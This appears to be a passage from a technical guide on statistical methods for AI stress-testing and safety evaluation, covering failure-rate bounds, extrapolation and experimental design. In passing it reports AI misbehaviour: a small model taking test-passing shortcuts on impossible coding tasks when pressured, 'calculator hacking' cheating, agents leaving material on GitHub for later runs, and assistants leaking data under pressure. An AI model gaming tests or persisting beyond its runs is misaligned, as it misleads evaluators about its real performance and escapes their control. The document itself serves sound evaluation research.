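After the correction for clustering, the frequentist 95% interval for the failure rate at level 2 is 4% to 12%, which includes the 10% limit. The method that produces this interval is meant to be right 95% of the time over many repetitions. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability of a claim, given the data and the prior. With vague priors, it would give a probability of about 91% that the failure rate is below 10%. The two results reflect nearly the same evidence, but a developer may find the probability easier to use.

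The practical disagreement is mostly about small samples. Miller prefers short formulas that anyone can check and that work well with many questions. Luettgau and colleagues reply that agent evaluations are too expensive to run on that many, and say their HiBayES framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points. It does this by *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the group has little data. At level 3, using a beta distribution with a ρ of 0.3, the estimated failure probability would be 68% for the worst scenario, which failed 8 times in 10, and 3% for a scenario with no failures.

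That advantage comes more from the hierarchy than from Bayesian statistics. Luettgau and colleagues mainly compare their method with t-tests on averaged data. A frequentist random-effects model also uses the individual results, separates the sources of variation and partially pools the estimates. The Bayesian version accounts more fully for the uncertainty in σ, which matters most with few clusters, but the evaluator has to choose priors and check that the simulation behind the posterior has worked. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds hierarchical models more flexible than the bootstrap but harder to compute, and notes that prior knowledge can be hard to quantify.

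*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, compared naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates that could make models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted a lot as the amount of data changed. On a benchmark for agents, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The hierarchical Bayesian models are available in the HiBayES software.

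The agent result favours Bayesian models when data are scarce, but their estimates can be stable without being accurate, because a prior that pulls every estimate towards the same value will stabilise them even if that value is wrong. A simulation with known failure rates would be a stronger test, because it would show how often each method's intervals contain the true rate. Both approaches will understate uncertainty if they leave out a source of clustering. A Bayesian model without an effect for the attacker, like a standard error that isn't clustered by attacker, wrongly treats one attacker's prompts as independent.

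## Few or no failures, and stress levels that were not tested

Suppose the developer retrains the customer-service assistant, and the new version leaks no data in 200 trials at level 0. The observed failure rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. But an assistant with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would have no failures in 200 trials 82% of the time, so the evaluator still has to work out how high the failure probability could be.

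### The bound from zero failures

If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. For 200 trials it is 1.5%. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is slightly higher, 1.8%.)

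To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 trials, and 0.01% requires 29,956. If the plan allows one failure, the 1% limit requires 473 trials. These tests are hard to pass even for a system well below the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

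The number of failure-free tests needed soon becomes impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident in its cars, and about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident.

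### When the trials are correlated

The 200 trials at level 0 are 20 scenarios with ten repeats each. If repeats of a scenario tend to agree, a record with no failures is more likely to occur by luck, so the upper bound on the failure rate should be higher. There are two problems with adjusting the bound by the design effect of 3.7 from level 3, which would treat the 200 trials as 54 independent ones and give a bound of 5.4%. First, the correlation at level 3 may not apply at level 0, and the evaluator can't estimate a design effect from data without failures because every scenario has the same result. Second, the design effect corrects a variance, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ between systems with the same intraclass correlation.

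| Assumption about the 20 scenarios | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 200 trials are independent | 1.5% |
| Beta distribution of failure probabilities, ρ = 0.08 | 2.0% |
| Beta distribution, ρ = 0.3 | 3.4% |
| Most scenarios never fail and the rest fail a third of the time, ρ = 0.3 | 4.7% |
| Any correlation within scenarios | 13.9% |

The last row treats each scenario as one trial that fails if any of its ten repeats fails. With no failures in twenty scenarios, the upper bound on the probability that a scenario fails is 13.9%. This bound also applies to the average failure probability of a single repeat, which can't be higher than that of a scenario. An evaluator who has no evidence about ρ should report this bound alongside a less cautious one. Running 200 different scenarios once each would avoid the problem.

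Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous trial failed. If X is the overall failure probability and Λ is the chance that a failure follows a failure, then

P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − X) · [1 − X(1 − Λ)/(1 − X)]^(n−1)

A system with X = 5% would pass 200 independent trials about once in 28,000 attempts, but if 90% of its failures were followed by another, it would pass a third of the time. Salako and Zhao find that in some situations a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in long runs, and a clean record contains no such evidence.

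### Intervals for small counts

When there are few failures, the choice of interval matters. The Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals are alternatives to the normal approximation (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) and the exact interval. The Wilson interval includes every failure probability p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible before any data are observed.

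| Method | 0 failures in 200 | 2 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% |
| Exact | 0% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 3.5% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for systems whose true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did so close to 95% of the time, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. The Bayesian method had some advantage because its prior matched the distribution that generated the scores, but it generally did at least as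 well as the normal approximation when they drew the scores from other distributions.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible scores, and it is much larger when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, 37% of experiments with 200 trials contain no failures. In those experiments, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width that excludes the true rate.

For safety claims, the exact interval is worth its extra width because it guarantees its stated coverage at any failure rate if the trials are independent. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. None of the intervals in the table accounts for clustering. In the simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

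Priors matter a lot when there are no failures. Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, lowers the one-sided 95% bound for 0 failures in 200 from 1.5% to about 1.0%. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao extend to correlated trials, asks the evaluator for less. The evaluator states only a prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most some small value ε, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits. For independent trials, that prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the rest just above the limit b. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that p is at most b is

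θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε = 0.1%, b = 1% and n = 299, a prior confidence of 50% rises to 94%, but one of 10% rises only to 62%, so evaluators with different priors can disagree about whether the same clean record is convincing.

### Infinite estimates

Zero counts also cause problems in regression. If a category has no failures, the likelihood keeps rising as the category's fitted failure probability approaches zero, so its logit has no finite estimate. Statisticians call this *separation*. Software typically stops at an arbitrary coefficient such as −20, with a standard error in the thousands. The usual test divides the coefficient by its standard error, so the result is not statistically significant even when the effect is as large as the data could show.

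Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, provides an example. Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open language model, four impossible programming tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. A follow-up message then asked calmly for a truthful answer, or said that only the visible tests mattered and that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable". The final answers contained the language of shortcuts in 0 of 20 calm runs and 11 of 20 pressured ones. The odds ratio is infinite. Several remedies give a more useful answer:

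| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | none |
| Firth's penalty | 50 | about 2.6 to 930 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors on both rates | 37 | about 5 to 1,100 |
| Exact (Fisher) | infinite | 4.2 to infinity |

*Firth's penalty* adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. For two groups, this has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to each, so the odds ratio becomes (11.5/9.5)/(0.5/20.5). A *weakly informative prior* on the coefficient similarly makes enormous effects unlikely in advance. A normal prior on the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5 gives a most probable value of about 37. The exact method leaves the estimate infinite but gives a finite lower limit. All these methods indicate that the odds ratio is well above 1, but none can determine whether it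 is 10 or 500.

These intervals assume that the 20 runs per message are independent, but they consist of five runs on each of only four tasks. Eleven flagged runs must come from at least three tasks. Even if all four tasks had more flagged runs under pressure than under calm, a sign test on the tasks would give a p-value of 0.125.

The scoring is a bigger concern because the scorer searched for phrases that included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut". Both appear in the pressure message, so a model that merely repeated the message would count as taking a shortcut. A stricter measure counts cases where the model passed all the visible tests but not all the hidden ones. By that measure the counts were 0 and 3, a difference that chance would produce about 23% of the time.

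Separation also happens with numbered stress levels. Suppose a robust system has no failures at levels 0 to 3 and five at level 4. The likelihood keeps rising as the logistic curve gets steeper, so the fit approaches a step with a failure rate of zero below level 4. If an evaluator instead assumes only that more stress never lowers the failure rate, the rate at level 0 is no higher than at levels 1 to 3, and all 800 trials without failures can be used to bound the level 0 rate. If the trials are independent, the upper bound is 0.37%, compared with 1.5% from the level 0 trials alone.

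### Below the mildest tested level

Ordinary use of the assistant is milder than level 0. Suppose it lies two steps lower, at level −2, although nobody has measured that distance on a scale made of deadlines and threats. The original data set has no trials at that level, so estimating the failure rate there from the failures at levels 0 to 4 requires assuming a curve that relates failure rate to stress level.

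The link function then matters a great deal. The *probit* link, which Bliss and Gaddum used for poisons, replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution. Its fit to the five rows has an intercept of −2.47 and a slope of 0.51.

| Link | Level 4 | Level 0 | Level −2 | 95% interval at level −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (Poisson, robust errors) | 36% | 1.2% | 0.23% | 0.09% to 0.55% |
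| Complementary log-log | 36% | 1.1% | 0.18% | 0.07% to 0.49% |
| Logit | 35% | 1.0% | 0.14% | 0.05% to 0.40% |
| Probit | 34% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.003% to 0.14% |

At level −2, the log link predicts one failure in about 440 trials and the probit link one in about 4,300. With the first three links, each further step down divides a small failure rate by a roughly constant factor (2.7 for the logit). With the probit link the factor grows, from 4.7 between levels 0 and −1 to 6.1 between levels −1 and −2, because the normal distribution has a thin tail.

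The data can't show which link is right. Even ten times as many trials with the same failure rates would leave all four deviances below the cut-off of 7.8. The intervals don't include this uncertainty, since each one assumes that its own link is correct, and the probit estimate is outside the logit interval. If each level has its own scenarios and the design effect is 3.7, the logit interval alone widens to 0.02–1.1%.

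Without a curve, the evaluator can conclude much less. If the trials are independent and ordinary use is no riskier than level 0, the 2 failures in 200 trials at level 0 give a one-sided upper bound of 3.1% on the failure rate in ordinary use.

### How toxicologists handle low doses

Regulators often want to keep a lifetime cancer risk below one in 100,000 or one in a million, but a typical animal experiment has about 50 animals per dose. Toxicologists avoid reading such small risks off a fitted curve. Instead, they estimate a *benchmark dose*, the dose that raises the risk by a moderate amount such as 10%, and use its lower confidence limit as a starting point. For many substances, they divide that limit by safety factors, often 100 in total. For carcinogens with no known safe threshold, US regulators usually draw a straight line from the starting point down to zero added risk at zero dose.

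This starting point is sensible because the four links nearly agree there in the constructed data. They put the stress level with a 10% failure rate between 2.31 and 2.48, although their estimated failure rates differ tenfold at level −2. The straight line is cautious as long as the true curve bends upwards at low doses. But it needs a scale with a true zero, which a count of tool failures has and the five levels of pressure lack. If eight tool failures raised an agent's failure rate by 10 percentage points, the line would assign an increase of 1.25 points to one tool failure.

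Toxicologists also use *model averaging*, which combines several curves and gives more weight to those that fit better. When the curves have the same number of parameters, a common choice is to make each weight proportional to e^(−deviance/2). The four links here get weights between 21% and 29%, and their average prediction at level −2 is 0.14%, the same as the logit's estimate. An interval for the average should also account for the disagreement between the links. The average still depends on which curves are included. All four fall smoothly towards zero, so their average does not account for a fault that causes failures at every level.

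### METR's time horizons

Estimates at the edge of the data can depend on the statistical model even when the evaluator isn't extrapolating far. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the logistic curve METR fits to AI systems' success on software tasks of different lengths. The task suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the standard fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

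In one test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This can only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so fitting even a few careless failures there requires flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain the fit. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. In a stress test, a couple of odd failures at the mildest level could distort the estimates at the most severe levels in the same way.

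METR also tried curves with thicker tails, a 99.5% ceiling on success, and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. They had mostly similar errors on task families left out of the fitting, so accuracy within the tested range did little to show which curve was best at its edge.

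An earlier version of METR's analysis unintentionally included a penalty that pulled every slope towards zero. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This matters to evaluators who use a penalty or prior to handle separation, because shrinking a slope also changes every estimate that depends on it. METR suggests that shrinking slopes towards their average across models would make more sense than shrinking them towards zero.

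METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Most of the alternatives gave results within its published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had scored high on a few of them.

### When stress causes a different kind of failure

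If failures under stress have a different cause from those in ordinary use, no curve fitted to the stress results can estimate the ordinary failure rate. For example, an assistant may leak data under a legal threat because it gives in to authority, but leak it in an ordinary conversation because it confuses two customers with similar names.

Engineers who test products at high temperature have the same worry, since they can learn little about how a plastic part ages on a shelf by melting it in an oven. They therefore accelerate only failures whose mechanism they understand, and check that the mechanism stays the same by opening up failed units and testing at several temperatures. A single chemical process usually gives a straight line when they plot the logarithm of lifetime against the inverse of absolute temperature, so a bend suggests that another process has taken over.

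An evaluator can do the equivalent by reading the transcripts. Suppose that two of the failures at each level in the constructed data set are confusions between customers. That makes 10 in 1,000 trials, a rate of 1.0% that doesn't depend on pressure, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.8% if the trials are independent. The failures caused by pressure are then 0, 3, 12, 32 and 68, and their rate at level −2 is probably negligible. The best estimate for ordinary use becomes 1.0%, seven times the logit extrapolation, although the total failure counts are the same. This method depends on classifying the failures correctly, which is difficult because the cause of an AI system's failure is seldom as visible as a melted part.

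Evidence from real use suggests that failure rates on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to how failure rates will change in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways for OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. The other took ordinary conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulated conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

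The simulation's estimated rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Assuming that each rate had not changed since the previous model was also hard to beat overall, because many rates barely changed. An evaluator with access to ordinary conversations should still prefer this method to extrapolating from stress tests, at least for failures common enough to appear in the sample. Public collections of chats also worked, though less well.

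### Weighting by ordinary use

To turn a stress curve into an overall failure rate, the evaluator needs to know how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that scores 94% or 86% depending on the mix of cats and dogs the tester chooses, and 90.7% with the actual mix in Germany.

Suppose that, in the company's logs, 3% of real conversations resemble level 0, and 0.8%, 0.15%, 0.04% and 0.01% resemble levels 1 to 4. At the observed failure rates, these conversations contribute 0.07 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other 96% are milder than anything in the test. If they are all at level −2, they add 0.13 points with the logit link and 0.02 with the probit. Good usage records therefore reduce the problem of extrapolation but don't remove it.

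### Sampling where failures are likely

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare failure rate directly. The evaluator tests risky inputs more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated p = (1/n) · Σ y_i · P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Here x_i is an input, P(x_i) is its frequency in ordinary use, and Q(x_i) is its frequency in the test. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q is above zero for every input that occurs in use and can cause a failure.

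Suppose 1% of ordinary requests concern accounts shared by two customers, and the assistant fails on 10% of those and on 0.001% of the rest. The overall failure rate is about 0.1%. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about two failures and have a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If the evaluator instead tests 1,000 requests of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.014 points. A random sample would need about 54,000 requests to match that. An even split is nearly ideal here. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when requests are sampled in proportion to their probability in ordinary use times the square root of their failure probability.

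The evaluator doesn't know those failure probabilities in advance, so the method depends on a good guess about where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. Their simulated walking robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts, and the predictor found a fall with about 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing. This works only if the final agent's failures are related to those of the earlier versions.

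In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models solving simple mathematics problems with changing names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their procedure tests some inputs, shifts the sampling towards values that caused failures, and repeats. For the same precision, it needed 156 times fewer model responses than uniform sampling in the best case, but only 3.7 times fewer in another. Kim and colleagues reported results only where they had found enough failures, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when failures are hard to find.

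The main weakness of importance sampling for safety testing is that its estimate can miss failures that don't occur in the sample. In the example with shared accounts, the 1,000 other requests would almost certainly produce no failures, and the estimate would come entirely from the shared accounts. But 1,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, three times the overall estimate. Kim and colleagues mix some uniform sampling into Q so that no failure can get an enormous weight, but this can't reveal a failure that no trial triggers.

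Researchers have tried to estimate the probability of rare model outputs without finding an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) fits a statistical distribution to a model's internal activations, then calculates how often they would fall in the region that produces a given output token. It does this by splitting the activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombining parts from different inputs as if they were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent, so the estimates can be biased. The method also extrapolates using an assumed distribution, and a single token is much simpler than a leak in a long conversation.

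### Failure modes nobody has seen

A bound on the known kinds of failure doesn't cover the kinds that testing hasn't yet revealed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. They can use the *Good–Turing estimator*, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. If six kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 200 ordinary conversations, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next conversation is 6/200, or 3%.

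Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. The idea is a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least u. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and after each trial multiplies it by

1 + λ(u − z)

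where z is 1 if the trial reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. As long as the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the evaluator can reject the claim with 95% confidence. With λ = 1 and no new kinds of failure, a limit of 1% takes 302 trials, almost the same as the 299 for a single planned test. One new kind of failure would multiply the stake by 0.01, however, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points.

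They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Coding agents apparently fail in a great many rare ways, although the number depends on how finely the clustering program divides them. The method can correct for a test that oversamples some tasks, but only if the evaluator knows how often each task appears in the test compared with real use. It also ignores severity, so a 1% chance of a new kind of failure could mean a spelling mistake or a deleted database.

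## Designing the experiment: levels, scenarios, repeats and stopping

An evaluator should name the main target of the experiment before choosing anything else, because different targets call for different designs. The target could be the slope of the curve, the stress level at which 10% of trials fail, the failure rate under mild stress, or the difference between two systems. The constructed data set has 1,000 trials, spread evenly with 200 at each stress level, and whether that was sensible depends on which of these the evaluator wanted to know.

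### How much a trial tells about the curve

The weight n·p(1 − p) from the binomial fit is the information that n trials at one level carry about the logit at that level. Its reciprocal is the variance of the logit estimated from those trials alone. The information per trial, p(1 − p), is 0.010 at level 0 and 0.229 at level 4, so one trial at level 4 carries as much information as 23 at level 0. The maximum is 0.25, at p = 50%.

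Trials at the 50% level alone can't determine the slope, though, because that requires two different levels. Suppose half the trials are at a logit of −η and half at +η. The most common criterion, *D-optimality*, minimises the joint confidence region for a and b, which here means maximising p(1 − p)·η. Moving the two levels apart gives more leverage on the slope but less information per trial. The product peaks at η = 1.54, where 17.6% of trials fail at the lower level and 82.4% at the upper one. Atkinson and Woods (2015) derive this result in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* and check that no third level would improve it.

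In the constructed data the 50% point is 4.61 and the slope is 1.00, so the best two levels are about 3.1 and 6.2. About 420 trials, split equally between these levels, would estimate the curve as precisely as the even spread does with 1,000.

But the evaluator's scale stops at level 4, so no trials can be run at level 6.2. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) shows that two levels are still enough when the scale ends too early, and that one of them can be at the limit. Here, that design puts half the trials at level 4 and half at about level 1.75, where 5.5% fail. The even spread is 77% as efficient, so 770 trials placed at these two levels would have done as well as 1,000 spread evenly.

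### Why not to use the optimal design as it stands

The formula depends on the parameters the experiment is meant to estimate, and *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995) points out that someone who knew them would have no need to run the experiment. The evaluator therefore has to guess their values. A modest error in the guess does modest harm. According to Atkinson and Woods, a design made for a slope of 1 is still 75% efficient if the true slope is 0.5, and 58% efficient if it is 2. But a large error can ruin the experiment. A design made for a slope of 0.5 is only 5.7% efficient if the true slope is 2, because almost every trial at the lower level passes and almost every trial at the upper level fails. The evaluator would then need 17 times as many trials as with the best design for that slope.

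With only two levels, the evaluator also can't detect a wrong curve, because any two-parameter curve can pass exactly through two points. Suppose the evaluator observed failure rates of exactly 17.6% and 82.4% at levels 3.1 and 6.2. The logit curve through those points gives a failure rate of 1.0% at level 0 and the probit curve gives 0.3%, and the evaluator couldn't use the data to choose between them.

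This makes the design a bad choice for a low-stress target. Its standard error for the logit at level 0 would be 0.26, smaller than the 0.34 from the even spread, but that figure depends on the logistic curve holding across three levels with no trials. The next table gives the best split of 1,000 independent trials among the five existing levels for each of three targets.

| Target | Best split | Standard error, even spread | Standard error, best split |
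|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 75% at level 1, 25% at level 4 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Level of 10% failure | 69% at level 2, 31% at level 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Logit at level 0, read from the curve | 92% at level 1, 8% at level 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

If you trust the curve completely, the best way to estimate the failure rate at level 0 is to run all the trials at other levels. Running all 1,000 trials at level 0 gives a standard error of 0.32, which is only slightly worse, and doesn't require a curve. I expect most evaluators who want to know the failure rate at low stress would readily choose to test at level 0.

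### A practical placement of levels

Toxicologists face the same problem, and most ignore optimal designs. In *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026) propose a compromise for experiments that measure a continuous response and fit a curve with a floor and a ceiling. Their design has eight equally spaced doses around the best guess of the curve's midpoint, plus an untreated control and the highest feasible dose. Each of the eight gets 7.6% of the observations, and the control and the highest dose get 19.6% each.

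If the guess is right, this design has 87% of the efficiency of the optimal four-dose design. Over a wide range of wrong guesses, its efficiency averages 73%, compared with 47% for the four-dose design. When even the rough position of the curve is unknown, the paper suggests running a pilot experiment first.

The exact weights don't carry over to pass/fail data, but the principle does. For a stress test it comes to this:

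- Run a small pilot to find roughly where failures begin and where they become common.
- Use four to six levels. A logistic curve takes two parameters, so five levels leave three independent checks on its shape.
- Include an unstressed control, made of ordinary requests with nobody pressing for anything forbidden. It is the only direct evidence about a floor of failures unrelated to pressure.
- Put more trials where failures are rare.

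The last item seems to contradict the information formula because the two serve different purposes. Atkinson and Woods give a rule of thumb that an informative experiment should keep failure probabilities between 15% and 85%, which only levels 3 and 4 satisfy. That rule is for estimating the parameters of a curve assumed to be correct. Estimating a rate without a curve requires enough failures, and ten expected failures take 1,000 trials at level 0 but 29 at level 4.

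Shifting trials toward mild stress barely reduces the precision of the fitted curve. If the evaluator had split the 1,000 trials into 400, 200, 150, 125 and 125 from level 0 to level 4, level 0 would have had twice as many trials as under an even split. The slope's standard error would still have been 0.10, and that of the 10% level would have risen only from 0.130 to 0.136. For most safety purposes, this uneven split is better.

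Pan and colleagues recommend a similar order for AI systems in general, testing representative conditions first and then probing the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe.

### Scenarios or repeats

Running each scenario ten times looks wasteful. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, 200 trials per level give as much information as 54 independent trials when split into 20 scenarios of ten repeats, and as much as 154 when split into 100 scenarios of two. If new scenarios took no effort to produce, the evaluator would run each one only once.

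They aren't free, because someone has to write each scenario, build its tools and files, and check that failure is possible in it. Let c₁ be the cost of a scenario and c₂ the cost of a trial. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and only the second part shrinks with repeats. For pass/fail trials the two parts are ρ·p(1 − p) and (1 − ρ)·p(1 − p). With k scenarios of m repeats,

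variance = p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / k

cost = k · (c₁ + c₂·m)

Multiplying the two removes k and leaves

p(1 − p) · [ρ·c₁ + (1 − ρ)·c₂ + ρ·c₂·m + (1 − ρ)·c₁/m]

The first two terms in the brackets don't depend on m. The third rises with m and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best m = √[(c₁/c₂) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a scenario costs as much as 20 trials and ρ is 0.3, the best number of repeats is √(20 × 0.7/0.3) = 6.8, or about 7. Anything from 4 to 12 repeats costs at most about 6% more for the same precision, so ten repeats were a reasonable choice if scenarios were expensive. If a language model writes the scenarios and each costs no more than a trial, the best number is 1 or 2. The same money would then give the precision of about twice as many independent trials as it would with ten repeats.

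Running each scenario at all five levels spreads its cost over five sets of trials. The cost ratio per level drops from 20 to 4, and the best number of repeats per level drops to about 3.

Repeats can only reduce the variance so far. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Minimising variance, as the formula does, also isn't the right goal when no failures are observed. In that case, using 100 scenarios instead of 20 lowers the most cautious upper bound on the failure rate from 13.9% to 3.0%, but adding repeats doesn't lower it.

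The scenarios should be a random sample of the tasks the claim is about. Wiesbrock warns against combinatorial testing, a standard software method that covers many combinations of conditions with few test cases. It finds faults well, but the failure rate it gives has no clear meaning because the selection ignores how often each combination occurs.

### Crossing scenarios with levels

In the constructed data, running the same scenarios at every stress level roughly halves the standard error of the slope, because differences in scenario difficulty largely cancel.

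If the evaluator replaces five separate sets of 20 scenarios with one shared set of 20, the height of the whole curve depends on 20 scenarios instead of 100. The standard error of the 10% level rises from about 0.25 to between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how the correlation changes between levels. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping all 100 scenarios, running each at every level, and running fewer repeats.

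Some scenarios cannot be run at every stress level. A threat of legal action, for example, makes sense from an angry customer but not from an automated inventory system. It is better to drop such a scenario from all levels than from only the upper ones, because otherwise the mix of scenarios would change with the stress level.

Each level also needs several wordings. If failure rates for wordings of the same level have a standard deviation of 8 points, the low end of what Dutta and colleagues found, using only one wording adds a standard error of 8 points to the level's estimate. Running more trials doesn't reduce this error, but using six wordings reduces it to 3.3 points. The evaluator can rotate the wordings so that each is used in an equal share of the scenarios.

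### Order, isolation and versions

Trials should run in random order, with all levels and systems mixed together. An evaluator who runs level 0 on Monday and level 4 on Friday can't separate the effect of stress from the effect of a provider's silent update on Wednesday. Atkinson and Woods allow for restrictions on the randomization, such as blocks. A natural block is one day's trials, with every level in equal proportion so that a bad day affects all levels alike. The judge, human or not, should also receive the transcripts in random order, preferably with the stress messages hidden if the failure can be scored without them.

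Every trial needs to start with no memory, files or accounts left over from earlier ones. Resetting the local machine isn't always enough, since agents in the AISI incident left material on GitHub for later agents. An evaluator can test for leaks between runs by planting a unique string in some of them and searching the others for it.

The model version, system prompt, sampling settings, tools, any filters and the judge all have to stay the same throughout the experiment. Pan and colleagues want incident rates tied to a versioned specification of the measurement, rather than treated as a property of the model alone, and want the affected tests rerun after any change of prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow. Some providers don't let customers freeze a version. In that case, the evaluator can repeat a fixed set of trials at the beginning and the end to check for changes, although a small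 set will detect only a large change.

### Is the experiment big enough?

*Power* is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For two systems tested on the same scenarios, Miller's formula gives the number of scenarios needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference across scenarios, σ² is the average variance of a single answer given the scenario, and K is the number of repeats. The subscripts A and B stand for the two systems.

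The patch lowered the failure rate at level 3 from 17% to 12%. If ρ is 0.3 and the scenarios' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 between versions, detecting this drop at level 3 alone takes 80 scenarios with ten repeats each, or about 300 with two each. With the 20 scenarios used, the smallest drop the test could reliably detect is about 10 points, so it was unlikely to settle whether the patch worked.

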